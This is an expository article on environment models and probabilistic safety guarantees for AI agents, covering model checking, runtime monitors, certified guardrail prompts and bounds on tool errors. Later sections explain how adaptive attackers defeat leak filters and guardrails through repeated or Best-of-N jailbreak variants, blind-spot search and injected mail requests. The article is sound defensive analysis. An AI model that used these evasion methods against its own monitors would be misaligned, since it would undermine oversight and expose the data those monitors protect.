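# Adversarial and Stochastic Environment Models in AI Safety Guarantees

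## Three ways to model what surrounds an AI system

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim that, under stated assumptions, some failure will not happen or will happen only rarely. Some assumptions concern the system itself, and the rest concern its environment, which is everything outside the system that affects what happens, including users, attackers, other AI agents, software tools, hardware and chance. Engineers can model an environment in three broad ways: as a source of chance events whose probabilities never change in response to the system, as an opponent free to do anything within stated limits, or as a mixture in which an opponent makes some choices and chance determines the rest.

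These models come from formal verification, a field of computer science in which researchers build a mathematical model of a system and prove whether the model meets a specification. Researchers now apply the same methods to agents built on large language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 such studies and notes that the randomness of language models breaks assumptions of classical verification. This leads researchers towards probabilistic guarantees. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, judges these more feasible for complex systems than worst-case guarantees, but warns that they depend on assumptions about the distribution of inputs, which may not hold in practice.

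### A mail assistant and its filter

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to send its mail. Before a message leaves, a filter checks it for confidential files and blocks it if it finds one. The system fails if a confidential message gets out. The company's recorded traffic contains 1,000 equally common types of confidential message, and the filter catches all but one of these types.

A confidential message drawn at random from that traffic gets out with probability 1/1,000. The filter itself is deterministic. It always lets the missed type through and blocks every other type, so the 1/1,000 comes entirely from the mix of messages.

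*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) starts from an invented example of a realistic job. An agent helps an employee email contracts to an outside vendor and might also send confidential data that the vendor has no right to see.

### Four models

The simplest model is a *Markov chain*, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the current state. No one makes any choices in this model. For the mail assistant, the type of each message is drawn at random from the recorded mix, and the filter blocks the message or lets it through.

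A *Markov decision process* adds choices by one party. In some states that party picks an action, and chance then draws the next state with probabilities that depend on the action. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid. If the robot chooses to go east from a certain square, it reaches the next square with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. In the mail example, chance draws the message, and the assistant chooses whether to send it or hold it for a human reviewer.

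A *two-player game* has an opponent but no chance. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) describes two players who push a pebble along the edges of a graph. One tries to make the resulting path satisfy a specification, and the other tries to prevent it. For the mail assistant, a hostile sender chooses the type of message, and the assistant chooses how to handle it.

In a *stochastic game*, two or more parties make choices, and chance determines part of each outcome. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in the 1950s (Parker, 2023, *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*). They suit cases such as an attacker and a defender in a security protocol. In the mail version, the sender picks the type, the assistant decides whether to ask for a review, and chance determines whether the reviewer notices the file.

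The models are nested. Fixing the opponent's behaviour in advance turns a stochastic game into a Markov decision process, as *Expectations or Guarantees?* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2014) says in almost those words. Fixing the system's behaviour as well leaves a Markov chain, in which every event has a definite probability.

A clever party reacts, so "how a party will behave" needs a precise meaning. The *history* is the full record of states, actions and outcomes up to a given moment. A *policy*, written π, is the rule the system uses to choose its actions, and a *strategy*, written σ, is the rule someone in the environment uses to choose theirs. (Much of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably.) Either rule may use the whole history and may involve deliberate randomness. A rule that uses only the current state is *memoryless*. A sender who tries one type of message after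 another and then repeats whichever got out needs a strategy with memory.

### Whose choice is it?

A Markov decision process has one set of open choices, and its definition does not specify who makes them. If the system makes them, a designer looks for a good policy, and it is enough that one exists. If the system is already finished, the choices can represent whatever the environment might do, and a bound has to hold for all of them. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define both problems on the same model. Synthesis requires a single strategy that achieves the property, while verification requires the property to hold under every strategy.

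The two are easy to confuse, as the vocabulary shows. *Exploiting Adjoints in Property Directed Reachability Analysis* (2023) lists "scheduler", "adversary", "policy" and "strategy" as names for one object, the rule that resolves the open choices. Theorists do distinguish *demonic* choices, which an adversarial outsider makes, from *angelic* ones, which go in the system's favour. *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism* (2025) describes the demonic reading as the usual one. Open choices can also represent ignorance. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) gives the example of a protocol whose processes flip coins to reach agreement. The coins have known probabilities, but nobody knows the order in which the processes will run, so the modeller leaves the order open.

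If the type of message sent to the mail assistant is the open choice, the highest probability of a leak over all choices is 1, because the sender may write the missed type, and the lowest is 0. An analyst who reports the lowest figure has shown only that someone could use the assistant without leaking anything, which is no guarantee if the sender is an outsider.

Using a single decision-maker to model both the assistant's and the attacker's choices is also a problem. A search for the best case then assumes that the attacker helps the assistant, and a search for the worst case assumes that the assistant works against itself. Separating their choices requires a game, in which the assistant and the attacker are different players.

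Recent work on language models often avoids the question by fixing the policy. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that takes a Markov decision process describing the environment, a language model that proposes an action in each state, and a formal safety property. The tool requires the language model to always give the same output for the same prompt. Its outputs then determine the action in every state, so only the environment's transitions are left to chance. *ProbGuard* (2025) likewise models an agent and its environment together as one stochastic transition system. Both are reasonable ways to get a number, but that number applies to an environment with fixed probabilities.

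### Three guarantees

Let ε be a small number, such as 1/1,000. A guarantee about a policy π can then take one of three forms:

- **Stochastic guarantee:** Pr(failure under π) ≤ ε, where one fixed distribution governs the inputs and events.
- **Worst-case guarantee:** for every σ, no failure occurs under π and σ.
- **Probability bound for every strategy:** for every σ, Pr(failure under π and σ) ≤ ε.

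A *fixed distribution* is a probability distribution that does not change in response to the system. We first consider what each line claims. Calculating the bound and solving the games behind the other two forms are separate problems.

The mail filter meets the stochastic guarantee with ε = 1/1,000 when failures are counted per confidential message and the recorded traffic is the fixed distribution. It does not meet the other two guarantees, because one possible σ is "always write the missed type", which makes the probability of failure 1.

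A different filter could secretly draw one of the 1,000 types at random for each message, let that type through and catch the rest. Its failure rate on recorded traffic is also 1/1,000, so no amount of testing on that traffic would distinguish the two filters by their average failure rate. But a sender facing the random filter gains nothing by choosing a type, since every type has the same 1/1,000 chance of getting through. Studying earlier messages doesn't help either, because each draw is independent. The random filter therefore satisfies the probability bound for each message, whatever strategy the sender uses. It still fails the worst-case guarantee, because an unlucky draw can let a message through.

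The guarantees differ only in the order of "for every" and "with probability". For the original filter, the probability is taken over message types, so the failure rate is small when averaged over types. In the bound for every strategy, "for every" comes first and covers the type, and the probability covers only the draws that the sender does not control. Reversing this order gives a third claim: "with probability at least 999/1,000, no sender can get a message out". The random filter never satisfies this claim, because whatever type it draws, some sender writes exactly that type. In practice, the reversed order describes a sender who can see the draw before writing, so the bound for every strategy depends on the draw staying secret.

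The policy also has a place in this order. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' condition for a stochastic game requires the system's side to have one strategy that meets the probability bound against every strategy of the other side. The company has to commit to a single filter that works against every sender, and it can't pick a new one after learning who is writing.

In general, "never fails" is a stronger guarantee than "fails with probability zero". Doyen and Guha (2026), in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, call a strategy *sure winning* if every possible outcome, however improbable, meets the goal, and *almost-sure winning* if the goal holds with probability 1 against every opposing strategy. They illustrate the difference with a sender who repeats a message over a lossy network until it arrives. If each attempt fails with probability p, the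 chance that k attempts all fail is pᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows, but an endless run of losses is still possible. A leak, however, happens at a definite step, after finitely many chance events that each had positive probability, so if a leak is possible at all, some strategy gives it a probability above zero. For failures like leaks, a bound of ε = 0 for every strategy therefore gives the worst-case guarantee again.

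The three forms can also be ordered by strength. A worst-case guarantee implies the probability bound for every strategy, and that bound implies the stochastic guarantee if one of the allowed strategies could produce the fixed distribution. The converse implications do not hold. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) notes for designers that a policy that is optimal against a random environment may not win against an adversarial one.

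The choice of model can change which policy looks best. Bruyère and colleagues describe a commuter who has to reach work within an hour. The car has the lowest expected time, 33 minutes, but heavy traffic can push it past the hour. The bicycle takes 45 minutes and is always in time. A better policy than cycling all the way is to wait for the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and cycle. This never takes more than 59 minutes and averages about 37.6, though it requires memory, since the commuter has to count the delays. A commuter who models traffic purely as chance takes the car, while one who has to be on time whatever happens rules it out. *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments* (Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli, 2012) poses a single control problem in both ways, first maximising the expected probability of meeting a specification and then maximising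 that probability against an adversary.

### Who adapts, and within what limits

An *adaptive party* is a user, attacker or other agent whose behaviour depends on how the system behaves. It need not be malicious. An *attacker* is an adaptive party that wants the failure to occur, such as someone who plants instructions in an incoming email, hoping that the assistant will reply with a confidential file.

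An employee whose legitimate attachments keep getting blocked will eventually find a format that goes through and tell colleagues about it. If the filter happens to miss leaks in that format, traffic shifts towards it even though none of them wants a leak. Participants in *Science of Safe AI* advised designers to assume that users will make errors, game systems and use them in unintended ways. This is a plausible expert judgement, not a measurement of how often it happens.

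Other AI agents can also adapt. The same workshop report gives the example of agents that negotiate meeting times on behalf of different people, and whose incentives do not all align. A supplier's agent that corresponds with the mail assistant may just be trying to get a better price, and may learn that certain phrasings draw out more information. Treating such an agent as an all-out enemy is probably too pessimistic. Parker describes game models for parties whose aims differ without being directly opposed, but these require the modeller to specify what each party wants. A bound that holds for every strategy does not require this knowledge, because it covers the careless employee, the bargaining agent and the attacker.

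A guarantee that covers "every strategy" still needs limits on the attacker, because no filter protects a company from an attacker who can switch it off. The *threat model* lists the attacker's knowledge, abilities and resources, and "for every σ" ranges over the strategies it permits. Solko-Breslin and colleagues state theirs explicitly for a monitor that checks each of an agent's actions before the action runs. The attacker may influence the agent's instructions and data, and knows the available tools, the security policy and how often the tools fail, but cannot bypass the monitor or rewrite the policy.

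They also assume that tool failures occur independently of what the attacker does. They suggest this could hold either because the tools receive only inputs an attacker cannot influence or because the tools themselves are robust, and they leave further validation outside the paper. Their method bounds the risk for any correlation between the tools' errors, but it takes each tool's own failure rate as an input that the attacker cannot change. The original mail filter would not meet this assumption, because whether it fails depends on the type of message, which the sender chooses.

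## How a probability bound is computed against a fixed distribution

Engineers have two main ways to compute the bound in a stochastic guarantee. In model checking, they write down a model with all its probabilities and solve it. In sampling, they run the system on test cases and infer from the results how high the failure rate could be. Tools for AI agents often combine the two, because someone has to estimate the probabilities in the model.

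### Solving a small chain

A Markov chain with four states can model one working session of the mail assistant. In *Work*, the assistant reads and drafts. In *Filter*, a confidential message is waiting to go out. *Leak* and *Finished* both end the session. From Work, the chain moves to Filter with probability 0.02, moves to Finished with probability 0.08 and stays in Work with probability 0.90. From Filter, it moves to Leak with probability 0.001, which is the share of confidential messages that are of the type the filter misses. Otherwise, the filter blocks the message and the assistant returns to Work.

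Let w be the probability that a session now in Work eventually leaks, and let f be the same probability for a session now in Filter. Each is an average over what can happen next:

w = 0.90w + 0.02f

f = 0.001 + 0.999w

A finished session can't leak, so finishing adds nothing to the first equation, which simplifies to w = 0.2f. Substituting this into the second gives f = 0.001 + 0.1998f, so f is about 0.00125 and w is about 0.00025, or one session in 4,000. A rough count gives the same result, since the assistant tries to send a confidential message about 0.25 times per session on average and each attempt leaks with probability 0.001.

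The unit matters when someone quotes the result. If the company runs 1,000 independent sessions, the chance of at least one leak is about 22%.

Real models can have millions of states, but the equations have the same form. A computer can also solve them by starting with w = f = 0, putting these values into the right-hand sides, and repeating with the results. The value of w is 0.00002 after two rounds and 0.000038 after three, and it keeps rising towards 0.00025. After n rounds, each value is the probability of a leak within n steps.

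Engineers usually write the requirement in *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), a formal language for describing what a chain does over time. It has symbols for "eventually" (F), "always" (G) and "until" (U), and an operator P that compares a probability with a limit. The formula P≤0.001 [F leak] means that the probability of eventually reaching a leak is at most 0.001. It is true in Work, where the probability is 0.00025, and false in Filter, where it is 0.00125. The formula P≤0.0001 [F≤3 leak], which only counts leaks reached within three steps, is also true in Work. To compute the probability itself, engineers write P=? instead of a limit.

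The tool in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* builds such a chain around a language model. Starting from the initial state, it turns each state into a prompt, reads an action from the reply and adds only the states that can follow that action. The Storm model checker then computes the exact probability that the property holds. In the paper's tests, the language models generally did worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning. One test environment is a four-by-four grid of ice with holes in it, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.33 and slips sideways otherwise. The computed probability is exact for this game because the 0.33 is one of its rules. For the mail assistant, the company would have to estimate every number in the chain, and the accuracy of the result would depend on those estimates.

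### Learning the chain from recordings

*ProbGuard* describes a monitor whose chain is built from traces, which are recordings of the agent at work. A domain expert first picks a few yes-or-no questions about the situation, called predicates. For a household agent cooking dinner, they are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than permitted. Three predicates give at most eight combinations of answers, and each moment in a trace falls into one of them. The expert also rules out impossible transitions, such as a car reaching its destination after a collision.

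The method next estimates the probability of each transition by counting transitions in the traces. In the stove example, 31 of the 184 transitions out of the state "stove off, agent in kitchen" lead to the stove being on, so the estimated probability is about 0.17. A plain count would give probability zero to possible transitions that never occur in the traces, so the method adds one to the count of every valid transition, a correction called Laplace smoothing.

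While the agent runs, a model checker computes the probability that it will stay safe, given its current state. The monitor intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold θ. In the stove example, the probability is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt. It can also stop the agent.

The learned probabilities contain sampling error, which the paper bounds with a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of traces, the safety probability computed on the learned chain lies within ε of the true one. Here ε is an error margin, whereas in the three guarantees above it was the failure limit. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces. The driving scenarios would need 185 to 1,016, but only without the smoothing and with a guarantee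 that covers only the monitored property.

The experiments used only 30 traces per scenario or task, so none of the learned chains carries the guarantee. The paper acknowledges this and presents the results as a test of usefulness. Even a certified chain would not help the mail company much, because a margin of 0.1 is a hundred times larger than the 1/1,000 the company wants to establish.

The monitor works to some extent as a warning device. The driving tests used the Apollo simulator, whose driving system contains no language model. At θ = 0.3, the monitor warned of every violation, up to 15.84 seconds ahead, and raised no false alarms on safe drives. In one scenario, though, the warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead. The longest warning was 38.66 seconds, at θ = 0.7, but the false-alarm rate on safe drives at that setting was 100%.

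In the household tests, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases without a monitor and completed 59.38% of its tasks. With a threshold of θ = 0.9, warnings in the prompt reduced unsafe behavior to 14.07% of cases and task completion to 47.74%. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe behavior to 2.60% and task completion to 10.42%. Dantas and colleagues cite the reduction in unsafe behavior from prompt warnings in their review. They call runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing safety on agents, but add that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They give seven of the field's nine principal claims the lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

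More traces would not fix a poor choice of predicates. The chain assumes that the future depends only on the current predicate values. If the risk also depends on something the predicates leave out, such as what a correspondent learned from earlier replies, the learned probabilities are biased, and the PAC guarantee does not cover that error.

### Bounding a failure rate from test samples

Sampling needs no model of how the system works. Suppose the company draws 3,000 confidential messages independently from its recorded traffic, runs them through a filter and finds no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. A higher miss rate would have produced this result less than 5% of the time, so 0.001 is the 95% upper bound. In general, n samples with no misses give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n.

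The 0.001 is an upper bound on the share of confidential messages that get through. The 95% means that if the company repeated the test many times with fresh samples, the computed bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The original mail filter, which misses exactly one type in 1,000, has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 samples.

When the sample contains misses, statisticians use the *Clopper–Pearson bound*. After k misses in m samples, the bound is the miss rate at which the probability of k or fewer misses equals the chosen error level. At a 5% error level, one miss in 3,000 samples gives a bound of about 0.0016, and three give about 0.0026. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.001 averages three misses in 3,000 samples, so the company needs either a better filter or a much larger sample before it can expect to certify 0.001.

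### Certified prompts for guardrails

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies this bound to filters, or guardrails, that consist of a general-purpose language model and a system prompt telling it to answer "block" or "allow". Designers often can't see the model's internal probabilities, so the main thing they can adjust is the wording of the prompt.

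The paper defines the risk of a prompt p as its missed-attack rate:

R(p) = Pr(the guardrail allows x | x is malicious)

The input x comes from a fixed distribution, and the guardrail always gives the same answer to the same input. The designer sets a target α and looks for a prompt p with R(p) ≤ α that lets through as many benign inputs as possible. The certificate must hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the test data, and the experiments use δ = 0.10.

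The simpler of the paper's two procedures, CPS, generates 20 candidate prompts from training data and then tests all of them on separate certification data. A bad prompt could look good by luck in any of the 20 tests, so CPS computes each Clopper–Pearson bound at an error level of 0.10/20 = 0.005, which keeps the total chance of a wrong certificate at or below 0.10. Of the prompts whose bound is below α, it picks the one that passes the most benign inputs. If no bound is below α, it returns no prompt.

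CRISP repeatedly rewrites its prompts based on test results. This can produce a good prompt where the fixed pool has none, but repeatedly testing on the same certification data would gradually fit the prompts to those data. CRISP therefore limits how much information the search receives about them. It first computes a bound from the training data and checks it against the certification data. If the check succeeds, the search receives only that result. If it fails, the search receives a rounded value and uses up part of a fixed budget. The search ends when the budget runs out.

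The table below shows how the two procedures performed on fresh test data from BIPIA, a public set of texts, some with hidden instructions. Each cell lists the missed-attack rate, then the share of benign inputs that passed.

| Model used as guardrail | Target α | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.84 | 0.02 / 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.86 | 0.11 / 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.88 | 0.20 / 0.86 |
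| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.10 | no prompt certified | 0.01 / 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.20 | no prompt certified | 0.14 / 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.30 | 0.17 / 0.86 | 0.18 / 0.89 |

Every certified prompt stayed within its target, both here and on a second, smaller set of prompt injections. Across the two sets, CPS failed to certify any prompt in four of twelve settings, while CRISP certified at least one in every setting. But CRISP was not always the better choice. With GPT-4o-mini at α = 0.10, its prompt blocked 42% of benign inputs, compared with only 16% for the CPS prompt.

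The task closest to the mail filter was spotting private information in an assistant's replies. At a target of 0.30, the CPS prompt missed 15% of disclosures and the CRISP prompt missed 22%. The unoptimised starting prompt missed 52%.

One successful test is weak evidence for a claim that should hold at least 90% of the time, so Jawad and colleagues split the BIPIA data 50 times and ran CRISP on each split. At a target of 0.20, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 of the 50 splits, and all 49 prompts met the target. At a target of 0.30, it certified a prompt in every split, and all 50 met the target. The average missed-attack rates were 0.09 and 0.15, well below the targets, which suggests that the bounds are conservative. Because all the splits came from the same pool of examples, these runs test the statistical method but not how well the bounds hold for new kinds of attack.

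These targets are also far looser than the mail company's 1/1,000. The BIPIA certification set had 903 malicious examples, so even with no misses, the CPS bound for 20 candidates would be about 0.006.

### What happens when the attacker may try again

The certificate covers one draw from the distribution of attacks, but a real attacker whose message is blocked can reword it and send it again. Jawad and colleagues tested this with Best-of-N jailbreaking. They made many variants of each of 30 malicious examples from the BIPIA test data, using scrambled letters, odd capitals, invisible characters, harmless padding and softer wording. An attack counted as successful if the guardrail allowed at least one of the first N variants.

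MIPROv2 and GEPA are optimisers that maximise average accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini as the guardrail, the MIPROv2 prompt reached a missed-attack rate of 0.8 by 40 queries, and the GEPA prompt reached it by 100. The CRISP prompt for a target of 0.10 stayed at or below 0.07 through 100 queries.

CRISP's prompt appears much more robust than its rivals, but the estimate comes from only 30 examples. A failure rate of 0.07 corresponds to about two failures, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound for two failures in 30 is about 0.20. The matching row of the results table also shows that a CRISP prompt rejected 42% of benign inputs, so some of the robustness may come from blocking many inputs of every kind. The attacker in this test also did not adapt, since every guardrail faced the same prepared list of variants.

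Jawad and colleagues call the experiment a diagnostic and state that the certificate does not cover repeated queries or adaptive adversaries. They also warn that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the underlying model can invalidate the certificate.

### Certifying a judge on its own training data

CPS and CRISP set aside labelled examples for certification, which is a drawback when labels are scarce. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses the same examples to train a safety judge and to certify it. A *PAC-Bayes bound* allows this by adding a penalty for complexity to the judge's error on the training data. Here the penalty depends on the number of bits needed to record the changes training made to the model, divided by the number of examples. A small number of bits can describe only a small number of possible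 judges, so it is less likely that one of them fits the data by luck.

The method therefore makes the changes very small. In one configuration of an 8-billion-parameter judge, they fit into 80 bits. On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labelled prompt–response pairs, the certified error limits for five judges ranged from 0.169 to 0.226 at 95% confidence. Ordinary fine-tuning needed at least 800,000 bits and gave a limit of 1.000, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. However, the judges it produced made slightly fewer errors in testing.

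The risk in these certificates is the judge's average error over prompts and responses from a fixed generator, the AI system that the judge monitors. Lamb and colleagues use "fixed" to mean that the generator's weights, decoding procedure and system prompt all stay the same, as does the distribution of prompts. That distribution may include attacks if the mix of attacks is the same in deployment. The certified error counts false alarms and missed violations alike, so it does not by itself limit the share of violations the judge misses.

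### Combining the errors of several tools

An agent's run may involve several imperfect tools, each with its own measured failure rate. The risk of the whole run depends on how the tools' errors are correlated. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute a bound on this risk that holds for every possible correlation.

In their worked example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to an outside vendor. A classifier puts the probability that A is sensitive at 0.9 and that B is sensitive at 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The outgoing file is sensitive if A was sensitive and the redaction failed, or if B was sensitive.

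If the three events are independent, the redacted part is still sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability that it or B is sensitive is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. In the worst case, redaction fails only when A is sensitive, which raises 0.09 to 0.1, and the redacted part and B are never both sensitive, so their probabilities add up to 0.3. A company that blocks any transfer with a risk of 30% or more would stop this one under the worst-case figure and allow it under the independence figure.

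Assuming that failures are independent can make the computed failure rate much too low. If an agent runs a redaction tool with a failure rate of 0.1 twice on the same file, and the second run misses any name the first run missed, the failure rate is still 0.1. Assuming independence would give 0.01.

The monitor automates the calculation using a security policy written in Datalog, a language of if-then rules. Before each tool call, it builds a graph of the run so far that links every file to the facts its sensitivity depends on. Calculating the worst-case risk exactly would require searching over all probability distributions that fit the known rates, which quickly becomes impractical because n yes-or-no facts have 2ⁿ combinations, or 64 for the six facts in the example. The monitor instead tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues prove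 that this shortcut can overestimate the worst-case risk but never underestimate it.

The test compared the monitor's results with the exact worst-case risk on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, InterCode and ATBench. On InterCode, with a permitted risk of 0.2, the monitor blocked every run that exceeded the limit and no others. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% of the runs over the limit. The calculation took an average of 0.22 seconds on InterCode and 0.30 seconds on ATBench. The test shows that the approximation is accurate and fast, but it does not measure real leaks, because most of the input probabilities were randomly generated. It also excluded longer runs, for which the exact risk could not be computed.

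Over a long run, the bound can rise to 1.0 even when each error is unlikely. If 1,000 messages each leak with probability 0.001, the worst case is that no two messages leak in the same run, which makes at least one leak certain. If the leaks were independent, the probability of at least one would be 63%. If the company has information about the real correlations, using it would lower the bound.

To estimate each tool's failure rate, an engineer runs the tool on a representative set of labelled cases and computes the Clopper–Pearson bound. The method assumes that an attacker cannot change these rates. If an attacker could word a document so that redaction always failed, the bound in the example would be 1.0 instead of 0.3.

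The table lists what each calculation averages over and what has to stay the same for its result to hold.

| Method | What the probability ranges over | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain for the mail assistant | The steps of a session, including the type of each confidential message | Every transition probability, including the 0.001 for a leak |
| *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* | Chance events in the environment | The environment's transition probabilities, the language model, its prompts and its random seed |
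| *ProbGuard* | Future behaviour from the current abstract state and, for the learning guarantee, the choice of traces | The behaviour of agent and environment, with no relevant history outside the predicates |
| Test on 3,000 messages | Confidential messages in recorded traffic, and the draw of the test sample | The filter and the mix of messages |
| CPS and CRISP, from Jawad and colleagues | Single malicious inputs, and the draw of the certification data | The selected prompt, the underlying model, the users and the mix of attacks |
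| PAC-Bayes bound, from Lamb and colleagues | Prompt–response pairs, and the draw of the labelled sample | The judge, the generator and its settings, and the distribution of prompts |
| Datalog monitor, from Solko-Breslin and colleagues | Sensitive files and tool errors in one run, under any correlation between them | The stated limits on each probability, whatever an attacker does |

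## How adaptation breaks the bound

Every bound in that table assumes that something stays fixed, and for the mail assistant, much of that depends on whoever writes the messages. The original filter always misses the same type of message. Even if the filter never changes, an attacker who can get the assistant to send confidential files can beat it by trying repeatedly, searching for the type it misses, knowing that type in advance, or changing how often messages reach it.

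### From one in a thousand to certainty

An attacker needs no skill to raise the chance of a leak by sending more messages. Suppose the attacker picks each message's type at random, from the same distribution as the recorded traffic. The chance of at least one leak in n tries is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which passes 50% at 693 tries and reaches the 63% given earlier at 1,000. The stochastic guarantee is still true because it covers only a single message, but the attacker decides how many to send.

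An attacker can instead keep a list of the types and try each one once. If they have no idea which type the filter misses, it is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so the chance of success by try k is k/1,000. That is one half by try 500 and certainty by try 1,000. The search works because the filter's blind spot is the same for every message. The random filter redraws its blind spot for each message, so earlier failures don't help the attacker choose what to try next.

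Feedback makes the search much more damaging. An attacker who works through the list without seeing which messages arrive gets exactly one file out in 1,000 tries. If they can see what arrives, they can keep sending the first type that gets through. About 500 of the 1,000 messages then leak on average, if the missed type is equally likely to be anywhere on the list.

An attacker who knows exactly which type of message the filter misses succeeds on the first try. One who has narrowed that type down to ten candidates needs at most ten tries. An attacker who owns a copy of the filter can run the search in private, so the company sees only the message that works. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) warn in *Strategic Classification* that secrecy is not a robust defence for classifiers, because details may leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions.

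The table gives the probability of at least one leak after a given number of tries.

| Tries | Random types | Each type once | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.100 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |

An attacker may also control how often the assistant reaches the filter. In the four-state chain, the assistant moved from Work to Filter with probability 0.02 at each step, which describes ordinary sessions. An attacker can raise this probability by planting requests for files in incoming mail. If it rises to 0.92 and the session still ends with probability 0.08 at each step, the chance of a leak per session goes from 0.00025 to about 0.011. The types are still random, and the filter still misses one in 1,000.

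If the attacker does not change the 0.02 but always uses the missed type, a session leaks with probability 0.2. If the attacker also changes the 0.02, the probability rises to 0.92. If the attacker can keep a session open indefinitely by sending more mail, the 0.08 falls to zero and a leak eventually happens with probability 1, even with random types. A model checker would solve each of these chains correctly, but the company solved only the chain for ordinary sessions.

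### How far a shift can raise the failure rate

Not every change in traffic is this bad, and a simple rule limits the damage from mild ones. Let P be the old distribution, under which failure has probability at most ε, and let Q be the new one. Suppose no event is more than r times as likely under Q as under P. Failure is itself an event, so

Q(failure) ≤ r × P(failure) ≤ rε.

If no type of message becomes more than three times as common, the mail filter's failure rate is at most 0.003. Once the allowed increase r reaches 1/ε, which is 1,000 here, the bound is 1, and every possible failure rate satisfies it. An attacker who knows which type the filter misses can reach this factor by raising that type from a thousandth of the traffic to all of it.

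The rule can cover an attacker who adapts, but only if the limit r applies to every message regardless of what happened before. Each message then leaks with probability at most rε given the history, so the chance of at least one leak in n messages is at most 1 − (1 − rε)ⁿ. With r = 10, even an attacker who knows the blind spot can hit it with probability at most 1% per message, so the bound for 100 messages is 0.63.

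Computer scientists study attackers of this kind in *smoothed analysis*, which lies between average-case and worst-case analysis. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) examines a version in which an adversary sees all earlier inputs and the algorithm's decisions, then picks the distribution from which the next input is drawn at random. This distribution cannot make any set of inputs more than r times as likely as it would be under the uniform distribution.

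They prove that, with high probability, n inputs from this adversary lie within a collection of roughly r times as many independent uniform draws, ignoring logarithmic factors. So for hitting a small set of bad inputs, a limited adversary who adapts is about as dangerous as a random sender who gets r times as many tries. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) uses the same kind of adversary and notes that its results extend to any known starting distribution. This extension matters because real mail is never uniform.

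All of this depends on having a reason to believe the limit holds. In early smoothed analysis, that reason was noise, such as measurement error, which slightly changes whatever input the adversary picks. A person's choice of file format isn't subject to comparable noise.

The limit is easier to defend when the designer can build it in. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, a design that builds such a limit into how an AI system chooses its own actions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a version that ranks human demonstrations by a score and picks at random from the top fraction q. It takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the demonstrators did. If one demonstrated action in a million is disastrous and q is 0.01, the system has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a disastrous action.

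Carey also shows that if a strategy might take an action that never occurs in the demonstrations, its guaranteed performance has no lower limit. The mail filter has the same weakness with message types absent from the recorded traffic, because going from probability zero to any positive probability makes r infinite.

### What a smaller ε buys

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the appeal of quantilizers with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. Picking at random is very likely safe, and adding more good apples lowers the risk further, but only for someone who picks at random.

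The next table applies this to three filters that each miss one type. Its middle columns give the upper limit rε for a single message.

| Types, all equally common | Ordinary traffic | r = 3 | r = 100 | Sender who knows the missed type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Under modest drift, reducing ε tenfold reduces risk tenfold. It also slows an attacker's search for the missed type, since an attacker facing 10,000 types needs 5,000 tries for a 50% chance of finding it. The delay may help a lot if each try costs money or raises an alarm, but very little if a script can send 10,000 messages overnight. A smaller ε makes no difference against an attacker who already knows the missed type.

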